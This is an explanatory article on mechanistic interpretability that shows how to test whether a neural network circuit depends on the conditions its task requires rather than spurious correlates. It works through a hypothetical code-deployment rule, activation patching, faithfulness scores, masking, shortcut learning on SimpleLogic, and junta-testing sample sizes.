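# Testing whether a neural network circuit uses the conditions its task requires

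## What does it mean for a circuit to track a condition?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of numerical steps, which training adjusts until the outputs are right. Nobody writes these steps by hand, and training doesn't produce an explanation of how the network reaches its answers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain this, usually by identifying circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers think carries out a given behaviour, such as adding two numbers or completing a sentence with the right name.

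The right answer to a task usually depends on particular facts in the input. A circuit may respond to those facts or to something that accompanied them in the training data, and on most inputs the answers will be the same either way. Researchers can test which it responds to by adding, removing or replacing facts in the input and checking that the output changes only when a fact that matters has changed. This practice has no settled name. It combines methods from research on image classifiers that learn the wrong cue and from experiments that decode or overwrite a network's internal activity.

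### A deployment rule and a misleading banner

Suppose a language model controls software releases. It should deploy a piece of code only if the automated tests pass (A) and a human reviewer approves (B). A and B are conditions, meaning facts stated or shown in the input that can be true or false, or more generally take one of several values. They are required conditions because, under the task's rule, the correct answer depends on them. The input also contains a banner (C), a line at the top that is either on or off. The correct answer does not depend on the banner, so C is an irrelevant condition.

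Suppose that in the training data the tests pass half the time and the reviewer approves half the time, independently of each other. The banner matches the approval in 98% of cases, whether or not the tests pass, and mismatches are equally common in both directions. The banner is then a spurious correlate, meaning an irrelevant feature that correlated with a required condition, or with the correct answer, in training. A shortcut is a computation that gets training cases right by using a spurious correlate. Here, the obvious shortcut is "A and C".

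When the tests fail, the shortcut and the true rule both hold the code back. They can differ only in the half of cases where the tests pass:

| Approval (B) | Banner (C) | Correct answer | Answer from "A and C" | Share of training cases | Share if A, B and C are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | on | deploy | deploy | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| yes | off | deploy | hold | 0.5% | 12.5% |
| no | on | hold | deploy | 0.5% | 12.5% |
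| no | off | hold | hold | 24.5% | 12.5% |

The shortcut fails in the two middle rows, where it holds back approved code when the banner is off and deploys refused code when the banner is on. In training that happens with probability 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, so "A and C" is right on 99% of cases. If A, B and C vary independently, the banner doesn't match the reviewer's decision half the time, so the error rate is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and accuracy falls to 75%. A program that never deployed anything would score the same, because the correct answer is "hold" in three cases out of four.

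Trained networks can rely on a shortcut instead of the condition their task requires. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left, the moons were in the other two corners, and the moons were smaller. Rules based on shape, number of white pixels or location all fit these data, so testing on similar pictures can't show which one the network uses. Accuracy dropped to random guessing once the experimenters controlled for location, which showed that the network had relied on it. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested a shortcut that held in most but not all training images. In one experiment, they blended a digit that matched the label into the corner of either 15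 in 16 or 127 in 128 images. No single block of layers accounted for the resulting loss of accuracy on clean images, so a shortcut may not be confined to one part of the network that a researcher could remove.

More test data helps only if it includes cases where the correlation breaks. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) considers a situation where the correlation never breaks, so a model that uses the genuine feature and a model that uses a proxy get identical validation results. The deployment example is easier because anyone can write an input in which the banner is on and the reviewer has refused.

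### Circuits, ablation and patching

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's original vector and everything that earlier layers have added. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (for multilayer perceptron, a small network of neurons). The attention part has several heads that work in parallel, each moving information from one token's stream to another's. The MLP then processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. In the deployment model, one head might carry the reviewer's verdict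 to the final token, where a later MLP combines it with the test result.

Every component adds its output to the same stream, so it can affect any later component. Researchers draw this as a graph with heads and MLPs as nodes, and a circuit is a part of that graph. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known circuit of 26 attention heads in the small language model GPT-2 that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some of the heads detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining name.

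Ablation is the simplest way to test such an account. The researcher replaces a component's activity with zero, an average or a value from another input, and checks how the output changes. Wang and colleagues preferred averages because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the usual level of activity. But an average preserves whatever was constant across the inputs used to compute it. If the tests passed in all of those inputs, the average would still carry "the tests pass", and the component that carries A would look unnecessary.

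Ablation also removes everything a component does, relevant or not. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits of attention heads and MLPs for six tasks in five models. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task only slightly more than ablating another task's circuit did. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points under one discovery method and 5.4 under another. A large drop in accuracy after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component carries information about any particular condition.

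Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the network on one input and saves a component's activity, then runs it on a second input with the saved activity copied in. The researcher then measures how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of two prompts, one asking where the Colosseum is and the other where the Louvre is. Only the landmark differs, so patching finds the components that handle the landmark, not those that handle English grammar.

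The result of patching depends on how the two inputs differ. If one input has approval and the banner on, and the other has neither, patching will find components that carry the difference but won't show which of the two conditions they carry. A minimal pair, two inputs that differ in only one condition, removes this ambiguity. Patching still won't reveal how the circuit handles anything the inputs share. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives an example from code completion in which both prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so patching misses the part of the circuit that copies the name.

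The result of copying activity between runs also depends on the direction of the copy. Heimersheim and Nanda work through a circuit that computes "A and B", which is also the form of the deployment rule. In one run, the tests fail and the reviewer refuses. In another, both conditions hold. Copying the activity that carries approval from the second run into the first doesn't change the output, because the tests still fail. Copying the activity that carries refusal from the first run into the second stops the deployment. The same component seems to have no effect in one experiment and to be essential in the other. This is called masking: one condition's effect is hidden because another condition already settles the output.

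### Represented, responded to, or used

"The model tracks approval" can mean three things. The first is that the network represents approval, meaning that a probe (a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity) can recover information about approval from that activity. The second is that some component responds to approval, meaning that changing approval alone changes the component's activity. The third is that the output depends on approval, meaning that changing approval alone changes the output on at least one input.

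A probe can recover a condition from a component that does not respond to it. If a component responded only to the banner, a probe on it would recover the reviewer's verdict with 98% accuracy on data like the training data, but changing the verdict alone would not change the component.

A neuron's response to a condition also doesn't show that the model's output depends on that condition. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a copy of a language model with one extra neuron that encodes the grammatical gender of a sentence's subject. The neuron responds to every change of gender, but it has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the output. They show that a search for features can combine this neuron's direction with a different one that does control whether the next verb is singular or plural. Interventions on the combination then make gender seem to control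 the verb. They found such spurious links in practice in a grammatical agreement task and in two-digit addition. On their account, getting the expected result from an intervention inside the network is necessary but not sufficient for a sound explanation.

If a circuit's output depends on a condition, something inside the circuit must respond to that condition, because the output can't change unless something that causes it changes. That internal response may be hard to decode. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied an image model trained to count objects. In the middle layers, probes on the image patches that contained objects recovered the count poorly, yet copying an object's activity from a two-object image onto the object in a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probes on these patches recovered the count more than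 90% of the time, but replacing the activity there no longer changed the answer. The evidence covers one model and 20 pairs of images.

Language models show a similar gap. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties such as part of speech from the internal activity of the language model BERT. They found that a probe's success at recovering a property does not predict how much the task needs it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for the truth of statements in Gemma-2-9B. Of the 100 internal features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Across five resamplings, removing these shared features flipped 10.5% of answers, compared with 5.9% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1.0% for random ones. On held-out data,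 the first two rates were closer, at 12.2% and 8.5%, so the shared features still had more effect, but the separation was far from clean.

Some philosophers use "represents" in a stronger sense. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) offers four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a mechanistic role in that behaviour. The inert gender neuron meets only the first condition. The weaker sense, which requires only that the information be recoverable, is more useful for distinguishing the claims.

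A circuit tracks approval only if its output depends on approval in the cases where the rule requires it to. The circuit "A and C" does not track approval, because changing the reviewer's verdict while holding the tests and the banner fixed never changes its answer.

### Why a faithful circuit can still use the banner

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour of the whole network. They keep the circuit, ablate the rest and compare outputs. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use a common version of the score:

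faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

Here m is the average logit difference between the correct answer and an alternative, "full" is the intact network, and "empty" is the network with the whole circuit ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full network, and a score of 0 means it does no better than the empty network, though scores can fall outside that range.

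Faithfulness compares a circuit with the network, and the task's rule affects the score only by determining which answers count as correct. If the network computes "A and C", a perfectly faithful circuit will too. The score is meant to measure whether the explanation fits the network, so a high score cannot show that the network uses the right condition.

A less obvious problem is that a circuit can score well without following the rule, even when the network does follow it. Suppose the logit difference is +1 for every right answer and −1 for every wrong one, and the empty baseline averages 0. The full network scores 1. On data like the training data, a circuit that computes "A and C" scores 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, well above the 0.8 that Rai and colleagues give as the usual target. When A, B and C are independent, the same circuit scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026)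 note in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that average faithfulness can mask failures on individual inputs, and here only those inputs distinguish the circuit's rule from the network's. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that, in the extreme case of a single input, a circuit can agree with the full model while computing a vastly different function.

A circuit can also score high on faithfulness when it combines different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit on a dataset that was half arithmetic and half a task of matching objects to boxes. That circuit scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as high as circuits found on each task separately. Those separate circuits scored only −0.17 and 0.12 on each other's task. Similarly, a deployment model that used the reviewer's verdict on some inputs and the banner on others could yield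 a single, highly faithful circuit.

The faithfulness score can also rank circuits wrongly. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits from four discovery methods. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit that scored better on faithfulness matched the model's answers less often on unseen prompts. They attribute part of this to ablation, which feeds the remaining components signals they would not normally receive. Some of the disagreement may also arise because the faithfulness score compares whole probability distributions, while the check on unseen prompts counts matching answers. Their validation sets had 100 prompts per task. A deployment dataset of that size, drawn like the training data, would contain on average one case in which "A and B" and "A and C" give different answers.

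## What should change when a condition is added or removed?

To find out whether a circuit follows "A and B" or "A and C", a researcher has to write inputs for which the two rules give different outputs. The researcher changes a condition and checks whether the resulting output is what the task's rule requires. The output should change on some inputs when a required condition is changed, but never when an irrelevant one is.

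### Three places to make the change

Changing the input to a fixed model, for instance by replacing "approved" with "refused", shows which conditions the model's output depends on, but not which components cause this dependence.

Changing the rule and the training data means training a new model. A researcher might add a security scan to the required tests and approval, then compare the new circuit with the old one. This comparison shows what kind of circuit training on a given rule and dataset produces. It is weak evidence about the original model, which has different weights.

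Ablating or patching a model's internal activity shows which components carry a condition. The choice of inputs still matters, because patching traces only what differs between the two runs being compared. An internal edit can also create a combination of activity that no input would produce, so a change in output after a patch doesn't prove that the output depends on the condition in normal use.

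### Predictions for three circuits

In the deployment example, every input has a line for each condition. Adding a condition means switching its line on, such as from "refused" to "approved", and removing it means switching the line off. (In some other tasks, anything the input doesn't mention counts as false, so adding a condition means inserting a sentence.)

The table gives predictions for a circuit that follows the correct rule, a circuit that uses the banner instead of the approval, and a circuit that deploys whenever at least two of the three lines are on. A is the test result, B is the approval, and C is the banner.

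| Change | Lines that are on | "A and B" (correct) | "A and C" | "At least two" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a required condition | A → A, B | hold → deploy | hold → hold | hold → deploy |
| Remove a required condition | A, B, C → A, C | deploy → hold | deploy → deploy | deploy → deploy |
| Add an irrelevant condition | A → A, C | hold → hold | hold → deploy | hold → deploy |
| Replace a required condition with an irrelevant one | A, B → A, C | deploy → hold | hold → deploy | deploy → deploy |

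Adding approval exposes the banner circuit but not the counter, because the number of lines that are on rises from one to two. Adding the banner exposes both but doesn't distinguish them. Only the replacement gives a different result for each of the three circuits, because it changes which lines are on while keeping their number at two. A researcher who recorded only whether the output changed would still score the correct circuit and the banner circuit the same, because both change their answer, though in opposite directions.

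Removing the approval reveals the counter's error only if the banner is on. If the banner is off, the count drops from two lines to one and the counter withholds the code, which is the correct answer.

These four changes can't detect a circuit that ignores the tests and copies the reviewer's verdict. The tests pass in every row, so the circuit's output would always match the correct column. Detecting it requires an input where the reviewer approves but the tests fail.

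### Masking

If the rule is "A and B", where A is passing the tests and B is the reviewer's approval, approval can't change the answer when the tests fail. A researcher who varied approval only on inputs with failed tests would see no effect and might conclude that a correct circuit ignores it. Each condition must therefore be tested on inputs where the other is true. If the rule were "A or B", each would have to be tested where the other is false, because one true condition is enough to make the answer true.

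Under US certification guidance, aviation engineers test the most safety-critical class of airborne software for "modified condition/decision coverage" (NASA tutorial, 2001). The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome of a decision independently of the others. For an AND of n conditions, n + 1 tests are enough: one with every condition true, and one per condition with only that condition false. Testing every combination would take 2ⁿ tests. An AND of 36 conditions would need 37 tests rather than about 69 billion, and the tutorial reports that real airborne software contains decisions of that length.

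The smaller test set misses some errors. For "A and B" it contains three inputs: both true, only A true, and only B true. A circuit that deploys whenever the tests and the reviewer agree would pass all three, but it would also deploy code that had failed its tests and been refused by the reviewer. NASA notes a similar gap for OR, where the minimum tests can't detect a program that wrongly requires exactly one condition to be true. Engineers can also read a program's code to see which conditions appear in it, but a researcher can't do this with a neural network, so the tests have to cover features that aren't in the rule, like the banner. Three conditions have only eight combinations, so it makes sense to run them all.

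Masking also misleads automatic searches for circuits. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes a search that starts with both inputs to an AND corrupted and restores them one at a time. Restoring the first doesn't change the output, so the search discards that component as irrelevant and leaves it restored. Restoring the second then changes the output, so the search keeps that component. The resulting circuit contains only one of the two components, and which one depends on the order of the search.

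Components that can substitute for each other behave like an OR. Heimersheim and Nanda discuss backup heads, which take over part of the work when a researcher ablates the head that normally does it. They cite a measurement by McGrath and colleagues in which the backup compensated for about 70% of what was lost. The original head's contribution was still visible but looked much smaller than it was.

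### Features that never come apart

If the banner matched the reviewer's verdict on every available input, a model's answers could not provide evidence for "A and B" over "A and C".

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, prove a version of this for training. If two rules disagree on a share p of inputs and no training example falls in that share, both rules give the same labels. A learning method then cannot tell which rule produced them, and the model it returns is wrong for at least one of the two. They show that with fewer than 1/(2p) random examples, any learning method will fail to identify at least one of the rules at least a quarter of the time. In the deployment data, "A and B" and "A and C" disagree on 1% of cases, so the threshold is 50 examples. If the banner never mismatched, p would be zero and no number of examples would be enough.

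Two rules can disagree on very few inputs even when the inputs look varied. György and colleagues compare "greater than" with "greater than or equal to" on pairs of random binary numbers. For 32-bit numbers, the rules disagree on about one pair in 4.3 billion.

A tester can write an input on which the two deployment rules give different answers, unlike a learning method that receives random examples. The tester can do this even if the banner always matched the verdict in training, but the model's answer may then be hard to interpret because nothing in training determined what it should be.

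Some pairs of features can't be separated by any input. If every test ran, "all tests passed" and "no test failed" are the same fact. NASA describes a related problem in decisions such as "(A and B) or (A and C)", where an engineer can't change the first A without changing the second. When two descriptions agree on every possible input, the model's answers don't depend on which one the circuit uses.

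Training on cases that separate two features doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the right one. In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) generated points on a plane with two yes-or-no labels that were normally related, plus some data in which the labels were independent. When the right feature was easy to learn, ordinary training worked until only about 1% of the data had independent labels. When the right feature required a more complicated boundary than the spurious one, networks relied more on the spurious feature, and adding independent data reduced that reliance.

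### The number of conditions as a cue

The number of conditions an input satisfies can be a spurious correlate, because when a rule requires several conditions, an input that satisfies many is more likely to satisfy the required ones. In the deployment training data, a circuit that deploys only when all three lines are on is wrong only when the tests pass, the reviewer approves and the banner is off. This happens in 0.5% of cases, so the circuit is right 99.5% of the time, more often than "A and C". Its accuracy falls to 87.5% when the three conditions vary independently.

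*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that used a cue of this kind. Its task, SimpleLogic, gives the model a list of facts, a list of if-then rules and a query. For example, the facts might be that Alice is happy and careful, and the rules might be "if happy and careful, then calm" and "if calm, then polite". The query "Alice is polite" is then true, with a reasoning depth of 2, because it follows in two steps. A query that doesn't follow counts as false. Each rule has one to three conditions, all of which must hold, so each is a small version of the deployment rule. The problems have 5 to 30 adjectives, up to four times as many rules, and depths from 0 to 6. The adjectives come from a fixed list, and their ordinary meanings don't matter.

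They first showed that BERT is large enough for the task by setting its weights by hand so that it solved every problem up to depth 10. Then they trained BERT on problems generated in two ways. In the "rules-first" set, a program picked facts and rules at random and worked out whether the query followed. In the "labels-first" set, the program decided which statements should be true, then picked facts and rules consistent with them. Both methods can generate any SimpleLogic problem, and the correct reasoning is the same for both. Each set had 560,000 problems, split between training, validation and testing.

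They also made a balanced version of the rules-first set, in which the number of rules no longer predicted the answer for problems with up to 80 rules. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent at four of the seven depths.

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules-first | Labels-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
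| Labels-first | Labels-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels-first | Rules-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Rules-first | Balanced | 99.0 | 98.5 | 96.7 | 88.3 |
| Balanced | Balanced | 99.4 | 99.2 | 97.8 | 94.4 |
| Balanced | Rules-first | 99.8 | 99.7 | 98.5 | 97.0 |
| Balanced | Labels-first | 99.6 | 99.6 | 93.1 | 68.1 |

The model solved new problems almost perfectly when they were generated like its training data, but sometimes did little better than chance on problems generated by the other method. A model trained on both sets scored at least 95.6% at every depth on both kinds of problem, but only 55.2% at depth 6 on a variant of the labels-first set with more alternative proofs.

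One of the cues was the number of rules. Adding a rule can never make a true query false, so queries are more likely to be true when there are more rules. In the rules-first set, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of problems with 80 rules. The strength of this link differed between the two sets, so a model that learned it from one would misjudge the other.

Zhang and colleagues argue that only the rules-first model's use of the number of rules can explain its lower accuracy on the balanced set. At depth 6, its accuracy drops 7.2 percentage points, from 95.5% to 88.3%. But the model trained on balanced data also did 2.6 points worse on the balanced set than on the rules-first set, so the balanced problems may be somewhat harder. The remaining difference still supports their conclusion, as does the improvement on labels-first problems at depth 6, from 57.3%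 to 68.1%, after balancing. However, most of the errors on those problems remained, which suggests that the number of rules was only one of several cues.

Other statistics predict the answer too. More facts make a query more likely to be true, and longer rules make it less likely, because more conditions have to hold. Balancing the data on all of these statistics at once requires generating many more problems than are kept. Among rules-first problems with 15 facts, 90.8% are true. Restricting these to a narrow range of average rule length raises the figure to 97.5%, and also fixing the number of rules at 58 raises it to 99.1%. In that last group, only 9 of every 1,000 problems are false, so 1,000 problems yield a balanced set of 18. A balanced set of 1,000 would take about 56 times as many problems, for this combination of values alone. Even balancing only the number of rules, up to 80, required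 generating ten times as many problems as were kept.

The same difficulty arises in research on language datasets. *Competency Problems* (2021) proposes that in complex language tasks no single feature, such as one word, should predict the label by itself. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) replies that a model able to exploit single words can also exploit combinations of them, so balancing each word separately still leaves spurious correlations. For a task like the deployment rule, the proposal can apply only to irrelevant features. Approval has to predict the answer because the rule never allows refused code to be deployed.

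### Later results on SimpleLogic

Training a model to work step by step greatly reduces the problem. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024), in *Reasoning in Transformers*, repeated the BERT experiment and found the same pattern. They then trained BART, a similar-sized model that can generate text, in two ways. One version wrote out a whole proof before answering. When trained on rules-first problems, it scored 75.2% on labels-first problems. Balancing the number of rules in training raised this to 83.2%, so it apparently still used the cue. The other version chose one rule at a time, and a conventional program applied the rule and updated the list of facts. It scored at least 99.8% on every combination of training and test set. This version had an easier task, though, because choosing the next applicable rule doesn't require guessing the final answer.

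The conventional program isn't essential. György and colleagues trained a transformer on rules-first problems with written reasoning that added one new fact at a time. The transformer answered all of the rules-first test problems correctly and 99.9% of the labels-first ones. The two experiments used different models and reasoning formats, so they don't show exactly why the whole-proof version of BART did so much worse.

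Larger language models can do well without training on the task. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy, M et al., 2025) introduced new test sets in the style of SimpleLogic, with depths up to 11. GPT-5 answered all 3,600 problems correctly, and all 3,600 in a second set that replaced the adjectives with random strings of characters. A model relying only on the number of rules couldn't get a perfect score, because that number never fully determines the answer. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 93% to 65% on the random strings, although the change doesn't affect the logic. Some of that drop may reflect failed replies, which the researchers counted as "false". A fine-tuned BERT model scored 71% on the ordinary words and 61% on the random strings.

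### Controlling length, number and order

Inserting a sentence makes the input longer, which can affect a model's answers whatever the sentence is about. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports performance drops of up to 17% for a Mistral model and 20% for a Llama model after the insertion of 30,000 whitespace tokens. Researchers usually control for length by comparing the input that has the extra condition with one that has neutral filler of the same length in the same place. To remove a condition, they replace its sentence with filler instead of deleting it.

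Whitespace is a poor choice of filler. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested a small Qwen model on a multiple-choice exam with inputs of 4,096 tokens. The model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with neutral text and 36.0% with whitespace. Hiding the filler from the model's attention also lowered accuracy. When the model had to find a four-digit code in a 32,000-token text, its accuracy was at least 96% with visible neutral text but about 50% when the same text was hidden and still took up positions.

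Filler also has to avoid competing with the real conditions. When Liu replaced the neutral text with sentences in the same format as the one containing the code, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% on inputs of 8,000 tokens or more. Most of the drop came from sentences that gave a different code for the same item. In the deployment example, "the reviewer refused the previous release" would be bad filler, while a sentence about the office's opening hours would probably be fine. These results come from models with at most 3 billion parameters (7 billion in one experiment) and from much longer inputs than a deployment request. The added length of a single sentence probably has little effect, but it is easy to check that the filler alone doesn't change the answer.

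The researcher can stop the number of lines that are on from predicting the answer by including equally many "deploy" and "hold" inputs at each number. This is impossible with only A, B and C, because the answer is always "deploy" when three lines are on and always "hold" when one is. It becomes possible with more irrelevant lines. Suppose there are four, and every input has four lines on. Half of the inputs have A, B and two irrelevant lines on, and the other half have only one of A and B on, plus three irrelevant lines. The total no longer predicts the answer, but the number of irrelevant lines that are on does, because it is two for every "deploy" input and three for every "hold" input.

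Varying the total from two to five fixes most of this. Inputs with one, two or three irrelevant lines on are then equally likely to have either answer, so the number of irrelevant lines on reveals the answer only when it is zero or four. A circuit could still subtract that number from the total, but the result is the number of required conditions that hold, which is what the rule depends on.

If the problems already exist, a researcher can instead compare only those with similar numbers of conditions. *Logical Phase Transitions* (2026) grouped logic problems into narrow ranges by number of premises. Accuracy still fell as the logical structure became more complex, so the number of premises didn't fully explain the drop.

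The order of the lines should also vary. If the approval always comes second, a circuit might respond to whatever is on the second line. Three lines can appear in six orders, so combining every order with all eight settings of A, B and C takes 48 inputs. Both inputs in a minimal pair should use the same order, so that only the condition changes.

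## How is dependence measured, and how many inputs does it take?

Running every combination is easy with three conditions, but thirty conditions have over a billion combinations, so the researcher has to run a sample and estimate how often each condition matters.

The usual measure is influence: the probability, over a stated set of inputs, that changing one condition alone changes the output. For a circuit f and a condition i,

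Inf_i(f) = Pr[f(x) ≠ f(x with condition i flipped)]

where x is a random input from the set. Bun (2022), in *Influence and Stability*, calls a condition pivotal at an input if flipping it changes the output there. Influence is then the share of inputs at which the condition is pivotal.

### Influence in the deployment example

Suppose the test result (A), the approval (B) and the banner (C) are independent and each is on half the time. In the circuit "A and B", the approval is pivotal whenever the tests pass, so its influence is 1/2. The test result also has an influence of 1/2, and the banner has an influence of 0 because it is never pivotal. The table adds four other circuits.

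| Circuit | Influence of A | Influence of B | Influence of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A and B" (correct) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| "A and C" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| "At least two" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Copy the approval | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "A or B" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The rule "A or B" has the same influences as the correct rule, but it deploys code that failed its tests. The researcher therefore still has to compare each output with the correct answer.

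Influence also depends on the inputs, so *Boolean PCSPs through the lens of Fourier Analysis* (2026) defines it relative to a probability distribution. In the circuit that deploys when at least two lines are on, flipping the test result changes the output only when the approval and the banner differ. They differ half the time on independent inputs but only 2% of the time on the training data. A researcher who sampled from the training data could easily conclude that the circuit doesn't use the test result.

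### When many conditions must all hold

If a rule requires n conditions to all be true, changing one condition changes the output only when the other n − 1 are true. When the conditions are independent and each is true half the time, the probability of this, called the condition's influence, is 2^−(n−1). With ten conditions, each has an influence of 1/512.

Now suppose the researcher draws random minimal pairs, each a random input and the same input with one condition flipped. The chance that m pairs all show no change is (1 − 1/512)^m. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one change, this must be at most 0.05, so m must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1/512), which rounds up to 1,533 pairs.

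| Conditions that must all hold | Influence of each | Random pairs for a 95% chance of seeing a change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 5 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 47 |
| 10 | 1/512 | 1,533 |
| 20 | 1/524,288 | about 1.57 million |

Because of masking, random sampling would need about 2,700 pairs per condition for a 95% chance of catching all ten. The researcher can avoid this by holding the other nine conditions true while testing each one. Each condition then needs only one pair, and eleven inputs cover all ten, as in the aviation tests.

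Accuracy on random inputs is equally uninformative here, because a program that never deploys anything is right on 1,023 of the 1,024 combinations. For functions that are rarely true, *Testing Juntas and Junta Subclasses with Relative Error* (Chen, Pires and colleagues, 2025) divides the number of inputs on which two functions disagree by the number on which the tested function is true. On that measure, the distance from the ten-condition rule to "never deploy" is 1 instead of 1/1,024. The paper's testing algorithms also receive random examples on which the function is true, because random inputs would almost never include one.

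### Showing that a condition has no effect

One changed answer shows that a circuit depends on the banner, provided that the same input always gives the same output. Showing that it doesn't is harder. If the banner's true influence is p, the chance that m random pairs all show no change is (1 − p)^m. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit on p of about 3/m. The limit is about 1% if 300 pairs show no change, and about 0.1% if 3,000 pairs show none.

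The limit assumes that the pairs are independent draws. If a researcher made 300 pairs by filling in ten templates with different names, and the model treats all versions of a template alike, there are only ten independent observations and the upper limit is 26%.

Even with independent draws, the limit applies to an average over the input set, so a strong effect on rare inputs can go unnoticed. For example, a circuit might follow "A and B" for every release except ticket number 4071, where it follows "A and C". If there are 10,000 equally likely ticket numbers, the banner's influence is 1/20,000. Testing 300 random pairs would miss it 98.5% of the time, and finding it with 95% probability would take about 60,000 pairs.

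No fixed number of random inputs removes this problem. Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Sparse Functions over the Reals*, describe a function that behaves well everywhere except in a tiny region, where its values are enormous. For any fixed number of queries, the region can be small enough that they will probably all miss it, however large the error there. They have to rule out such functions by assumption.

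### Testing many conditions at once

A deployment request might contain 1,000 lines that could affect the output. Bounding each line's influence at 10% would take about 30 pairs of inputs per line, or 60,000 inputs in total. A method from research on juntas needs fewer inputs. A k-junta is a function that depends on at most k of its variables, so "A and B" is a 2-junta however many other lines the request contains.

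A junta tester checks whether a function depends on more than k variables without examining each variable separately. Blais (2009), in *Testing Juntas Nearly Optimally*, gives an algorithm that works roughly as follows for the 1,000 lines:

1. Draw a random input, then make a second input by redrawing every line that the tester has not yet identified as relevant.
2. If the two outputs match, start another round. If they differ, at least one of the changed lines must matter. Find one by switching half of the changed lines, checking whether the output changes, and repeating the search in the half responsible. This takes at most ten further inputs.
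3. Hold that line fixed in all later rounds. If the tester finds more than k relevant lines, it rejects the function. If it completes 12(k + 1)/ε rounds without doing so, it accepts.

The tester always accepts a k-junta. If a function is ε-far from every k-junta, meaning it differs from each one on at least a fraction ε of inputs, the tester rejects it with probability at least 2/3. If a function is not a k-junta but is closer than ε to one, the tester may accept or reject it.

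The tester needs O(k log k + k/ε) inputs, where O(·) leaves out constant factors. This bound doesn't depend on the number of candidate variables because Blais sorts them into random groups and searches for a relevant group, which limits the length of the search. For k = 2 and ε = 0.1, the tester uses at most 360 rounds of two inputs each, and three searches add at most 30 inputs, for a total of at most 750. A million lines would raise the total only to 780. The tester never rejects a true 2-junta, so running it three times and rejecting if any run rejects lowers the chance of missing a function that is ε-far to under 4%.

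This tester chooses some inputs after seeing earlier outputs. Chen, Servedio and colleagues (2017) prove in *Settling the query complexity of non-adaptive junta testing* that a tester that fixes all its inputs in advance needs about k^(3/2)/ε of them, ignoring logarithmic factors. When k is two or three, the difference is small, and a researcher might prefer to run all the prompts in one batch.

A 2-junta test accepts "A and C" as readily as "A and B", so it doesn't show which two lines a function uses. A researcher who knows the task's rule can skip the search, hold A and B fixed, redraw the other 998 lines together, and compare the outputs before and after. If the output never changes across 300 such comparisons, the joint influence of the 998 lines is at most about 1%. Blais proves that a set of variables has at least as much influence as any part of it, so this limit also applies to each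 line separately. Blais defines influence by redrawing a line, whereas the earlier definition uses flipping. If on and off are equally likely, a redrawn line keeps its old value half the time, so flipping any single line changes the output at most about 2% of the time.

The influence of a set of variables has several reasonable definitions, and *Influence of a Set of Variables on a Boolean Function* (2021) compares four. Ben-Or and Linial define it as the probability that, when the other variables have random values, some choice of values for the set would change the output. In the ticket example, this gives the banner and the ticket number a joint influence of 1/2, because whenever the tests pass, some combination of the two changes the answer. Under Blais's definition, their influence is about 1/20,000. Ben-Or and Linial's definition better matches a concern about rare failures, but estimating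 it requires searching for the combination that changes the output.

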